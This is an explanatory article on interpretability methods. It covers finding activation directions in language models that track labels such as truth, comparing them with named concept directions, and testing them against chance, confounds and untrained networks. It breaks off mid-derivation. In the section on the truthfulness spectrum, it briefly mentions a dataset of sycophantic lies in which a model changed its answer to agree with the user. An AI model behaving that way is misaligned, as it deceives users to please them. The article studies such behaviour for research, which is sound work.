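# Directions in model activations that track labels but match no named concept

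## What does it mean for a direction to track a label but match no named concept?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work concerns activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes an input. Researchers look for weighted combinations of these numbers, called directions, that rise and fall with some property of the input, such as the mood of a sentence or the truth of a claim. They can name a concept first, collect examples with and without it, and fit a direction to the examples. Or they can use a statistical method to find the directions along which the activations vary most, and then try to work out what these mean.

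A direction found by a statistical method may separate true statements from false ones quite well yet resemble none of the directions that researchers fitted to named concepts. It may represent a concept nobody had thought of, or something less interesting, and telling which takes several kinds of evidence.

### Activations, directions and scores

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, and each layer holds a list of d numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers usually pick one layer and one token, so that each input x has a single activation h(x), a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction is a vector v of length 1 in that space. The score of an input is the projection of its activation onto the direction:

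s(x) = v · h(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v_d h_d(x)

In plain terms, the score measures how far the activation reaches along v.

Interest in scores rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a version of it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In this version, a concept can correspond to a direction, the score approximates how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activations shifts the model's behaviour to match. They regard this as an approximation that holds in some settings and list counterexamples in which a representation spreads over several interacting subspaces. A direction that tracks a label may therefore capture only part of a representation that has no single direction.

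### Three ways to obtain a direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It subtracts the mean activation h̄ from each of the n activations and forms their covariance matrix:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

The variance of the scores along a direction v is vᵀCv. In PCA, the first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance, and each later component is the direction with the greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The sign of a component is arbitrary because v and −v describe the same line, so a correlation of −0.6 with a label is as strong as one of 0.6.

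A component found this way can still line up with a label. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran PCA on the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2 models for sets of simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the top two components separated true statements from false ones. They had built these datasets so that little besides truth varied, which makes such a result easier to get. Some studies also use the labels before running PCA. *Truth is Universal* (2024) first averages the activations of true statements and of false ones, and reports that one component explains about 60 per cent of the remaining variance for affirmative statements.

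A linear probe does use labels. It is a small classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activation into a probability that the concept is present:

p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training fits the weights w and the offset b to the labels yᵢ (1 or 0) by minimising the cross-entropy −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))]. The direction is w, rescaled to length 1.

The difference of means needs no training at all:

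θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of examples that have the concept and μ⁻ is the mean activation of examples that lack it, so θ is the vector from μ⁻ to μ⁺.

The two labelled methods can give different directions for the same concept. Marks and Tegmark explain that this can happen when another feature varies in the data along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. A logistic probe tilts away from that feature to sort the statements better, so it no longer points along the truth direction. (To sort new data of the same kind, they multiply the difference of means, θ, by Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance within the two classes, and this tilts it in a similar way.) A named direction is therefore an estimate, and two competent teams can get different estimates for the same concept.

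### An invented example

In an invented example, a team collects 200 statements, 100 true and 100 false, and records one activation of 4,096 dimensions for each. It already has three named directions, for certainty, sentiment and formality. It runs PCA on the 200 activations and finds that the scores on the third principal component have a correlation of 0.6 with truth. It then computes the cosine between this component and each named direction. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is u · v, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. All three cosines are between −0.10 and 0.10.

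A correlation of 0.6 is substantial but imperfect. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the average true statement scores 1.2 standard deviations above the average false one. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the best single cut-off classifies about 77% of statements correctly. A cosine of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report a similar case in a real model. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the model's stated confidence. On held-out questions in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the first explained up to 55 per cent of the variance and the second up to 85 per cent, yet the cosine between the two probe directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. A team whose only named direction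 was stated confidence would have found a direction that tracks correctness but does not match the one they had named.

However, the near-right angle does not hold under every way of fitting the directions. The two probes were trained on activations from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating. When Miao and Ungar instead took differences of means under a single prompt, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both. Whether a direction matches a named concept can therefore depend on the method and text used to fit the named directions.

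### Why the list of names is short

Researchers have to write the list of concepts before they fit any directions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that probing needs labelled data for a concept defined with some precision, so it finds only what researchers were already looking for. PCA doesn't need labelled data, so it can find a direction that the list does not cover.

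In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero. They distinguish what only humans know, what only machines know, and what both know, and argue that most interpretability research looks only at the shared part. A list of three concepts covers a tiny part of that shared knowledge. A component that falls outside the list may still track something people can name, such as the length of a statement, its topic, or how famous the city in it is, so the first place to look is among other human concepts.

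### Five claims that are easy to run together

The team in the invented example doesn't have enough evidence to say that the model has its own concept of truth, distinct from certainty, sentiment and formality. That would be a natural way to describe the result, but it makes five claims, and the team has evidence for one of them and part of another.

The claim that the component tracks the label is about a set of data. A correlation supports it, preferably one computed on statements that weren't used to choose the component. The correlation of 0.6 was computed on 200 statements, and it may not hold for statements on another topic or in another style.

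The component lies outside the named subspace. This one is geometry. The named subspace holds the three named directions and every linear combination of them, so the team has to measure the component against the whole subspace, which three separate cosines do not do. (Nor does a right angle between two directions mean that their scores are unrelated in the data.)

The component adds label information only if its scores help predict truth beyond what the scores for certainty, sentiment and formality already predict. The angles between the directions can't show whether this is so. If the true statements in the set also happen to sound more certain, the certainty scores may already contain all the component's information about truth. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes measuring the information that a probe can use beyond a given baseline, which in the invented example would be the three named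 scores.

Reading information from a direction with a probe can't show that the model uses that direction, because a network can carry information that plays no part in its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of information that persists from the embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents its input tokens. Testing for use requires removing the direction from the activations, or adding more of it, and seeing whether the output changes. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for six properties of a prompt, including whether it asks for an explanation suited to a researcher or to a small child. Probes read this property with accuracy of 83 per cent or more in the three larger Qwen3 models, but steering along the probe's direction hardly changed the answers. Li and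 colleagues conclude that the models encode the property without acting on it. That may go too far, since they steered on school mathematics problems, where the intended audience has little room to affect the answers.

Researchers disagree about whether a model must use a direction for it to count as a "feature" or "representation". Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, one of which requires that the system use the information to perform its task. The component in the invented example does not yet meet either standard.

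Another claim is that the component stands for one property that somebody can state. This requires a description that predicts the scores of new inputs, and the claim can fail even when the other four hold. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural description in human terms. A direction may also have a clear description at each end but none for the whole. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) took principal components of a set of steering directions and labelled them afterwards. One runs from concrete to abstract, which is a single property. Another runs from emotions to careers, and it is hard to say what property increases along it.

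### What else the component could be

Five explanations could account for the invented component. More than one can be true at once, because PCA finds directions of high variance and does not separate the causes of that variance.

The component may be a concept that was not on the list. It could be truth, since the team had truth as a label but had not fitted a direction to it. It could also be a closely related concept, such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot separate truth from these two using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

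The direction may be a mixture of named concepts. Small cosines with each named direction make this less likely but don't rule it out, because the difference between two nearly identical directions is almost perpendicular to both. A mixture can also be nonlinear. For example, the direction might track certainty only in formal sentences.

It is also possible that the component tracks certainty well and the named certainty direction tracks it badly. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how easily this can happen. They trained probes for 148 objects in an image-recognition network, with 50 positive and 50 negative pictures each. For every object they then trained a second probe whose "positive" pictures were ones without the object that the first probe had wrongly accepted. The standard probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the deliberately wrong ones 74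 per cent, and the mean cosine between them was 0.62. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures the concept it is named after. The experiment used images, and how far the figures carry over to language models is an open question, but one cause is general. There were so few examples in so many dimensions that every training set was perfectly separable. Many directions could therefore separate the positives from the negatives, and which one a probe found depended partly on the training algorithm.

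A confound is a property that accompanies the label in the dataset but isn't what the label means. For truth, an obvious confound is how likely the text is. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigns to the text. A component that tracked only this probability would separate the true statements from the false ones very well.

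The last possible explanation is that the direction matches the label by chance. Sharkey and colleagues warn that spurious correlations are a considerable risk because activations have so many dimensions. The risk grows with every component, layer and label that a team inspects before reporting the best match. That match therefore needs to be compared with what the same search would find by chance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) accounts for its choice of layer this way, by comparing its results with those obtained under shuffled labels (a permutation null).

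## Why do principal components line up with labels?

PCA does not use labels, but a component can line up with one because the label accounts for much of the variance in the activations. The match can also occur by chance, or because PCA produces the same few shapes from almost any smooth data. The size of the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

### The variance that a label contributes

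Suppose that half of the statements in a dataset are true and half are false. Let δ be the difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻. The overall mean lies halfway, so the true class has its mean at +δ/2 from it and the false class at −δ/2. The class means alone therefore have the covariance

½(δ/2)(δ/2)ᵀ + ½(−δ/2)(−δ/2)ᵀ = δδᵀ/4

Each activation also differs from the mean of its own class. If Σ_W is the covariance of these differences, the total covariance is

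C = Σ_W + δδᵀ/4

The scores along a unit vector v have variance vᵀΣ_W v + (v · δ)²/4. The second term is the label's contribution, which is largest when v points along δ and zero when v is perpendicular to δ. The correlation between the scores and the label is (v · δ)/2 divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

The factor is ¼ when half the statements are true. If a fraction p is true, the factor is p(1 − p), which falls to 0.09 when one statement in ten is true. Researchers can therefore move a truth component up or down the ranking by changing the mix of statements.

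Suppose that δ has length 4 and that the activations within each class have variance 1 in every direction. The label direction has variance 1 + 16/4 = 5 and every direction perpendicular to it has variance 1, so the first component is the label direction. Its correlation with the label is √(4/5), or 0.89. If the statements also differ in length, and this gives a direction perpendicular to δ a variance of 9, that direction becomes the first component and the label direction becomes the second, though it still separates true statements from false ones as well as before.

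If length instead has variance 5, the same as the label direction, then so does every direction in the plane containing the two. PCA may return any of them, including one at 45 degrees to both. Along that component the class means are only 2.83 apart, so its correlation with the label is 1.41/√5 = 0.63, and its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the length scores. Long true statements sit at one end and short false ones at the other, and no single property increases from one end to the other. With these numbers, a component 48 degrees from the label direction would have a correlation of 0.6 with the label, the same as the third component in the invented example had with truth.

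Exact ties in variance don't occur in real data, but near ties have much the same effect in a small sample. If the true variances of two components are 5 and 5.5, their scores for 200 statements will typically have a covariance of about 0.37 by chance, which is enough to rotate the components by about 28 degrees.

### More than two classes, and neural collapse

With K classes, the label contributes the covariance of the K class means. Subtracting the overall mean makes the class means, weighted by class size, sum to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. A true/false label takes up one dimension, and a label with four topics can take up three.

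In neural collapse, the variation within classes disappears and only the class means are left. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured this in image classifiers, using three types of network and seven datasets. They kept training the networks after the training error had reached practically zero. In the last layer, the activations of each class shrank towards the class mean. The means of the K classes moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. As the within-class covariance Σ_W approaches zero, the class means account for all the variance, so the first K − 1 components must track the label.

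Even then, a single component need not correspond to a single class. If the means of K classes are equally spaced, all K − 1 dimensions they span have the same variance, just as truth and length did in the earlier example. With ten classes, PCA can therefore return any nine perpendicular directions in the space of the class means.

Later work qualified the 2020 result. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training error reaches zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows an image classifier whose activations collapsed on the training images but not on test images, and reports several settings in which more collapse in training was associated with worse test performance. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that collapse depends on several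 conditions, including the number of parameters, the training loss and the course of optimisation.

Language models do not meet the original conditions for neural collapse. Their classes are the tens of thousands of possible next tokens. K equally spaced class means need K − 1 dimensions, so this many classes would need far more than the 4,096 in the invented example. The same words can also have several reasonable continuations, so the training error cannot fall to zero. And truth is not one of the classes. Neural collapse is therefore a poor explanation for a truth component in the middle of a language model. It is a more plausible explanation for a component in the last layer of a model fine-tuned to sort texts into a few categories.

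### Labels that the first components miss

A label can be easy to read from the activations and still contribute little variance. If δ has length 0.6 and the variance within classes along δ is 0.01, the projection onto δ has variance 0.10 and a correlation of 0.95 with the label. If fifty unrelated directions each had variance 1, the direction of δ would be only the 51st principal component.

In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) reports a signal of this kind in a small world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next in its surroundings. The network kept a running state of 256 numbers and learned simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Aadithiyan trained a logistic probe to recognise steps where the observations differed more than usual from the model's predictions. On the cart task, the probe ranked such a step above an ordinary one 86 per cent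 of the time, and its output mostly followed how often the predictions had recently been wrong. The probe's direction lay 88 degrees from the subspace of the first 50 principal components, so anyone who inspected only those components would have missed it.

That angle is larger than the roughly 64 degrees expected between a random direction in 256 dimensions and a 50-dimensional subspace. Part of it may arise because the logistic probe tilts away from unrelated variation, and the activations vary most along the first components. Measuring the angle for the same label's difference of means would show how much remains without this tilt. The angle was similar on all three of Aadithiyan's tasks, but the interpretation of the signal was less stable. In a stricter test that held the current surprise fixed, against a chance level of 0.5, the probe scored 0.72 on the cart task and between 0.32 and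 0.40 on a pendulum task.

PCA can also miss a label when there are too few examples. With 200 statements in 4,096 dimensions, noise alone gives some directions a high variance in the sample. In the simple case where the variance within classes is 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory shows that the first component points even roughly towards the label direction only if |δ|²/4 is greater than √(d/n), where n is the number of examples. In the worked example, |δ|²/4 is 4 and √(4096/200) is about 4.5, so PCA would miss the label direction even though its true variance is five times that of any other direction. Real activations have most of their variance in far fewer than 4,096 directions, so the threshold is usually lower. Even so, failing to find a truth component in 200 statements is weak evidence that there is no truth direction.

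### When a component corresponds to one factor

Suppose that a handful of separate factors, such as truth, length and topic, generate the variation in the activations. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) give conditions under which a method that uses no labels is certain to recover these factors. They write the activations as e = Dz, where z holds the values of the factors and each column of D is the direction of one factor.

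PCA recovers the factors, apart from their order and sign, when the factors are uncorrelated, their directions are at right angles, and their variances are unequal. Truth and length had equal variances, which violated the last condition.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated, but it doesn't require the factors' directions to be at right angles. ICA recovers the factors, apart from their order and scale, if they are independent and at most one of them follows a bell curve. Two bell-curve factors rescaled to equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so their original directions can't be recovered from the data. ICA could separate truth from length in the tied example even if length follows a bell curve, because the scores along the label direction have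 two humps, one for each class.

Neither guarantee covers correlated factors, and concepts in real data are often correlated. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. In the invented example, if true statements also sound more certain, PCA and ICA could both return a blend of truth and certainty. Leemann and colleagues propose two methods that can handle correlated factors, but both rely on small changes in different factors affecting an image in separate ways, and text has no obvious equivalent of pixels. The theorems also assume that there are as many factors as dimensions.

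Even independent factors can end up in the same components. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a small transformer on sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five independent random processes, then looked for the components that showed each process most clearly. Components 3 and 4 showed one process best, but they also clearly separated the outputs of two others. For all five processes, the chosen components separated the outputs of at least one other process. Two of the processes were of the same type with slightly different settings, and the components chosen for either one separated the outputs of the other almost perfectly. The cause could be overlapping directions or similar variances, but not correlation, since the processes were independent. Similar variances seem likely for the two processes that were almost alike.

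Levinson did better with a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Levinson grouped the learned directions into clusters and found a separate cluster for each of the five processes. On new data, each cluster explained between 31 and 89 per cent of the variance in the correct beliefs about its process. These figures come from the best of many settings, so they are probably somewhat too high.

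Components also leave out a great deal about the data. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three datasets with identical principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. Readers couldn't distinguish these datasets from the components and their variances alone.

### How many matches chance produces

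PCA can extract 199 components with nonzero variance from the 4,096-dimensional activations of 200 statements. The components' scores are uncorrelated, and together they can reproduce any list of 200 labels exactly. Their squared correlations with the label therefore add up to 1, even for labels assigned by coin toss. So some components must track the label, with a typical correlation of about 0.07.

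Searching many components makes larger correlations likely to appear by chance. Suppose the team in the invented example inspects the first 50 components at each of 30 layers, which gives 1,500 correlations. If the label were unrelated to the activations, each correlation would have a probability of about 0.0045 of exceeding 0.2 in size, so about 7 of the 1,500 would do so by chance. If the correlations were independent, the largest would typically be about 0.25, and it would exceed 0.29 in one search out of twenty.

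Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so their correlations with a label are not independent. The expected number of chance correlations is still 7, but they come in clusters. One search may find none, and another may find the same accidental match at ten layers in a row. A correlation that persists from layer to layer is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

Shuffling the labels deals with both problems. The team assigns the 200 labels to the statements at random, recomputes all 1,500 correlations and keeps only the largest in absolute value. It repeats this, say, 999 times. The 999 maxima show how strong the best match can be by chance, and they account for the similarity between layers because each shuffle applies to every layer at once. If none of them reaches the largest correlation found with the real labels, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The correlation of 0.6 in the invented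 example would pass this test easily if the 200 statements are independent of one another.

The shuffled searches have to include every choice the team made after looking at the labels. If the team also tried three token positions and two definitions of truth, it searched 9,000 correlations. It doesn't have to repeat PCA for each shuffle, because PCA doesn't use the labels. But if it averages true and false statements separately before running PCA, as *Truth is Universal* does, it has to redo both steps for every shuffle.

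A team that wants a shortlist of components and can tolerate a few mistakes may find the maximum too strict. In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) compare finding concept directions to finding genes linked to a disease, where researchers test thousands of candidates and expect most to be irrelevant. They suggest the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the J p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than jα/J, where j is its rank, and accepts it and all the smaller ones. With 1,500 tests and α = 0.05, a correlation of 0.2 would make the list only if at least 135 correlations were that strong. They point out that the guarantee assumes independent tests, and neighbouring layers violate that assumption.

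A low p-value rules out only chance as the reason a component lines up with the labels. For example, a component that tracks statement length would pass all of these tests if the true statements were longer than the false ones.

### Held-out data, related prompts and resampling

Held-out data offer a simpler protection. The team runs PCA on half of the statements, picks the component that best tracks truth, and then computes that component's correlation on the other half. This leaves only one correlation to test, so the 1,500 candidates no longer matter. It also gives a fairer estimate of the association's strength, since luck usually inflates the best of many correlations. The drawback is that using fewer statements makes the estimate less precise. With 100 statements, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.71.

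Both shuffling and splitting work only if each statement is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 200 statements in the invented example are 20 facts, each worded in ten ways, and the wordings of a fact have almost the same activation. The team then has about 20 separate examples. At most 19 components per layer can distinguish the facts, or 570 over 30 layers, and about 3 of these would have a correlation of 0.6 or more with truth by chance. Shuffling the 200 labels one by one would make the evidence for any of these 3 look overwhelming. The team has to shuffle the labels of whole facts and keep all the wordings of a fact in the same half of the data. The same applies to statements that share a template or are about the same city.

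A component can have a real association with the label and still be an arbitrary direction, as when truth and length account for equal variance. Resampling can reveal this. The team draws 200 statements from its dataset with replacement (or whole groups, if the statements are related), runs PCA again, and measures the cosine between the new component and the original, ignoring the sign. It should compare the original with whichever new component matches it best, because two components with similar variances may swap order. If the component changes direction from one sample to the next while the plane it shares with its neighbour stays the same, the data support a claim about the plane but not about the component.

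### Untrained networks

None of these tests shows that the model learned anything about the label. Even a network with random weights produces similar activations for texts that share words, so a label that tends to occur with certain words can correlate with one of its components. To check for this, the team runs the same statements through several networks with the same architecture but random weights, and repeats the whole search on each, including the choice of the best component and layer. The team uses several networks because any one may be unusual. If the best correlation in the untrained networks were 0.55, against 0.6 in the trained one, most of the association would probably come from the text.

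A second version keeps the trained token embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. A component that still correlates with the labels may reflect what the model learned about single words, and has little to do with how it combines them into a statement. If the correlation is high in an untrained network, this method can't reveal a representation of truth with this dataset, though the trained model may still have one. The team then needs statements whose words are less predictive of the label.

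### Waves in smooth data

PCA can also produce an orderly pattern from data that contain none. Dyer and Kording discuss Shinn's 2023 work on "phantom oscillations". When neighbouring points in a dataset resemble each other, as with successive moments in a recording, the scores on the principal components rise and fall in waves, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the pattern for a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction. At step t of n, the score on the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The score on the first component therefore falls steadily from one end of the walk to the other, the score on the second falls and then rises again, and each later component adds another half-wave. Plotting the scores on two components against each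 other produces smooth loops that are easy to mistake for meaningful structure.

These waves can closely match a label. If a label changes once, halfway along the sequence, its correlation is 0.90 with the first component of a random walk and 0.30 with the third. The 200 separate statements in the invented example have no natural order, so they are fairly safe from such misleading matches. The risk is greater for successive tokens in a long text, statements about successive years, and checkpoints saved during training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to such checkpoints and treats a curve in the plot as meaningful only because a separate measurement, the error on unfamiliar inputs, follows the same trend.

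Some waves reflect real structure in the data rather than being phantoms. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives wave-shaped PCA coordinates for sets of words from symmetries in the statistics of language, so those waves reflect how people use the words. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes phantom waves as usually having a different frequency in each component, with the most variance in the slowest waves. The network in that study learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei, and the first two components of its learned representations of proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness would not produce that pattern in the first components, because consecutive numbers always alternate between even and odd.

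Shuffling the labels does not rule out phantom waves. It destroys the order of the labels as well as their link to the activations. Shuffled labels rarely match a slow wave, so the real correlation looks unusually strong by comparison. A fairer comparison keeps the labels in order and replaces the activations with random walks of the same length.

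## How can a component be compared with named directions?

In the invented example, the component has small cosines with the certainty, sentiment and formality directions, so it looks unrelated to all three. Whether it is unrelated depends on the size of cosine expected by chance, how the activations vary, and the angles between the named directions.

### What a cosine of 0.10 means

Suppose w is a unit vector drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along the component, the cosine between w and the component is w's coordinate on that axis. By symmetry, this coordinate has mean 0, and all the squared coordinates have the same average. Since they add up to 1, each averages 1/d, so the cosine has standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.016, and about 95 per cent of random directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

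A cosine of 0.10 between a component and a named direction means that only 1 per cent of the component's squared length lies along that direction. But a uniformly random direction would almost never reach a cosine that large, because 0.10 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

A cosine near zero is weaker evidence still, since almost any two directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular. Research on the causal inner product shows how easily this default can look like a discovery. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed this measure in 2024 as a better way to compare concept directions than the ordinary cosine. It relies on the unembedding vectors, one per token, with which a language model turns its last activation into a score for each possible next token. If Γ is the covariance matrix of these vectors, the causal inner product of u and v is

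⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Γ⁻¹ v

Under this product, concepts that can change independently of each other should be at right angles. It equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction.

Later work reported that hierarchical concepts, such as animal and mammal, also form right angles after whitening. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with random concepts and with opposites, and found the same right angles. Whitening itself produces these angles. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening would make every token's vector perpendicular to every other, whatever the tokens meant. Real vocabularies are larger, but in thousands of dimensions the vectors are still nearly perpendicular. A right angle after whitening is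 therefore poor evidence that two concepts are unrelated, since opposites form one too.

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested more directly whether the particular directions in Γ matter. They tried to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. They whitened both spaces, rotated one onto the other, and measured how closely the transported direction matched the one fitted in the target language. Then they repeated this with matrices that had the same eigenvalues as Γ but random eigenvectors. The real matrix beat a plain rotation without whitening in 50.3 per cent of cases, and the random matrices did so in 51.0 per cent. Neither improved on the plain rotation overall, so there was no benefit to attribute to the choice of eigenvectors, and the result is weaker evidence about the inner product than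 it seems. The test also covers only transport between languages.

In the same study, Acharya and colleagues found a reason to distrust uniformly random directions as a baseline. They ranked the eigenvectors of Γ from most to least variance and measured how much of the total variance they had to include to cover half of a direction's squared length. The average was 76 per cent for random directions and 93 per cent for concept directions, so the concept directions lay mostly where the unembedding vectors vary little. The pattern also appeared in sparse autoencoder directions and in probes. Neither involves taking a difference of means, which could produce the pattern by cancelling whatever two paired words have in common.

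### Correlated scores at nearly right angles

The cosine depends only on the two directions. Whether their scores vary together depends on the data as well. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance of the scores along u and w is

(1/n) Σᵢ [u · (hᵢ − h̄)] [w · (hᵢ − h̄)] = uᵀCw

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation of the scores:

r = uᵀCw / √(uᵀCu · wᵀCw)

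The covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, equals the ordinary cosine when the activations vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, it gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance.

The formula becomes simpler when u is a principal component. Such a component is an eigenvector of C, so Cu = λu, where λ is the variance of its scores. The correlation is then the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations:

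r = (u · w) · √λ / √(wᵀCw)

A component and a named direction can be nearly perpendicular and still have strongly correlated scores. For example, a component with variance 100 and a named direction at a cosine of 0.10 are 84 degrees apart. The rest of the named direction is perpendicular to the component. If the activations have variance 1 along that part, scores along the named direction have variance 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then 0.10 × 10/1.41 = 0.71, so each set accounts for half of the variance in the other.

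Two directions can also be close in angle while their scores are only weakly correlated. Suppose a named direction has a cosine of 0.90 with a component, which puts them 26 degrees apart. If the variance is 1 along the component and 100 along the rest of the named direction, the correlation between their scores is only 0.20. The team in the invented example therefore needs the standard deviation of each set of scores before it can interpret its three cosines.

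A principal component exactly perpendicular to a named direction has scores uncorrelated with that direction's scores, but only on the activations used to fit the PCA. On new statements the covariance matrix is different, so the two sets of scores may well be correlated. Two perpendicular named directions can have correlated scores even on the original activations.

Two sets of scores may correlate partly because both track the label. If each has a correlation of 0.6 with truth and they are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.36. To leave this part out, a team can replace C with Σ_W, the covariance within the true and false classes. Other weightings are possible, such as by how much each direction matters for a task.

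### Does the weighted cosine predict anything?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared the two cosines in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also built a set of sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and an "expectation-inverted" set, in which the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. They tested each probe on the other datasets and measured its success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe scores a random true example above a random false one (0.5 is chance).

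The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes explained 98 per cent of the variance in how well one transferred to the other's data, compared with 56 per cent for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. A probe trained on definitional truths scored 0.99 on empirical ones, while a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitional truths, but the plain cosine did not distinguish such cases. Ying and colleagues attribute this failure to the thousands of dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. The activations had 8,192 dimensions, but the effective number was below 100 according to the main text and below 200 according to an appendix.

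Ying and colleagues leave open the theoretical reason for such a close fit, but a little algebra explains most of it. Suppose that the probe for dataset B comes from linear discriminant analysis, which makes its weights w_B proportional to C⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference of means in B. Then Cw_B is proportional to δ. The weighted cosine between probe A and probe B is therefore the correlation between A's scores and B's labels, divided by the highest correlation that any direction could reach, so it already measures how well A works on B. Ying and colleagues used this type of probe in their simulations, where the weighted cosine explained at least 95.7 per cent of the variance and the plain cosine as little as 1.2 per cent. Their main experiment used logistic regression, but those probes were almost perfect on their own datasets, so the relation should hold approximately. The 98 per cent is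 good evidence that the weighted cosine is the right measure of whether two directions sort the same statements alike, but it does not independently explain why they do.

They also trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction classified between 85 and 100 per cent of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. The next four also worked well across datasets, although all five were perpendicular to one another. So if the team in the invented example found that its component was perpendicular to a fitted truth direction, the component could still be tracking truth.

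After removing the shared directions, Ying and colleagues also found directions that classified one dataset well and the others at close to chance. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly raised the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered it.

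Their plots also show that true and false statements overlap along the first components, which have the most variance, so these components don't separate the two labels.

### The whole named subspace

A component can be a combination of named directions even when no single name seems to fit it. Suppose a team has 100 named directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and a component of length 1 has a cosine of 0.10 with each. The squared cosines add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is the component's squared length, so the component is exactly the sum of the named directions, each multiplied by 0.10.

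A component can have a low cosine with each of a few named directions and still lie in the subspace they span, if two of those directions are nearly parallel. In the invented example, suppose the certainty and formality directions have a cosine of 0.98, which puts them about 11 degrees apart. A component that points along the difference between them has a cosine of 0.10 with one and −0.10 with the other. It fits the team's results and lies wholly within the named subspace. If the three named directions were instead at right angles to each other, cosines of at most 0.10 would put no more than 3 per cent of the component's squared length in that subspace.

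To cover every case, the team projects the component onto the subspace. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the k named directions. The projection of u is Pu, where

P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

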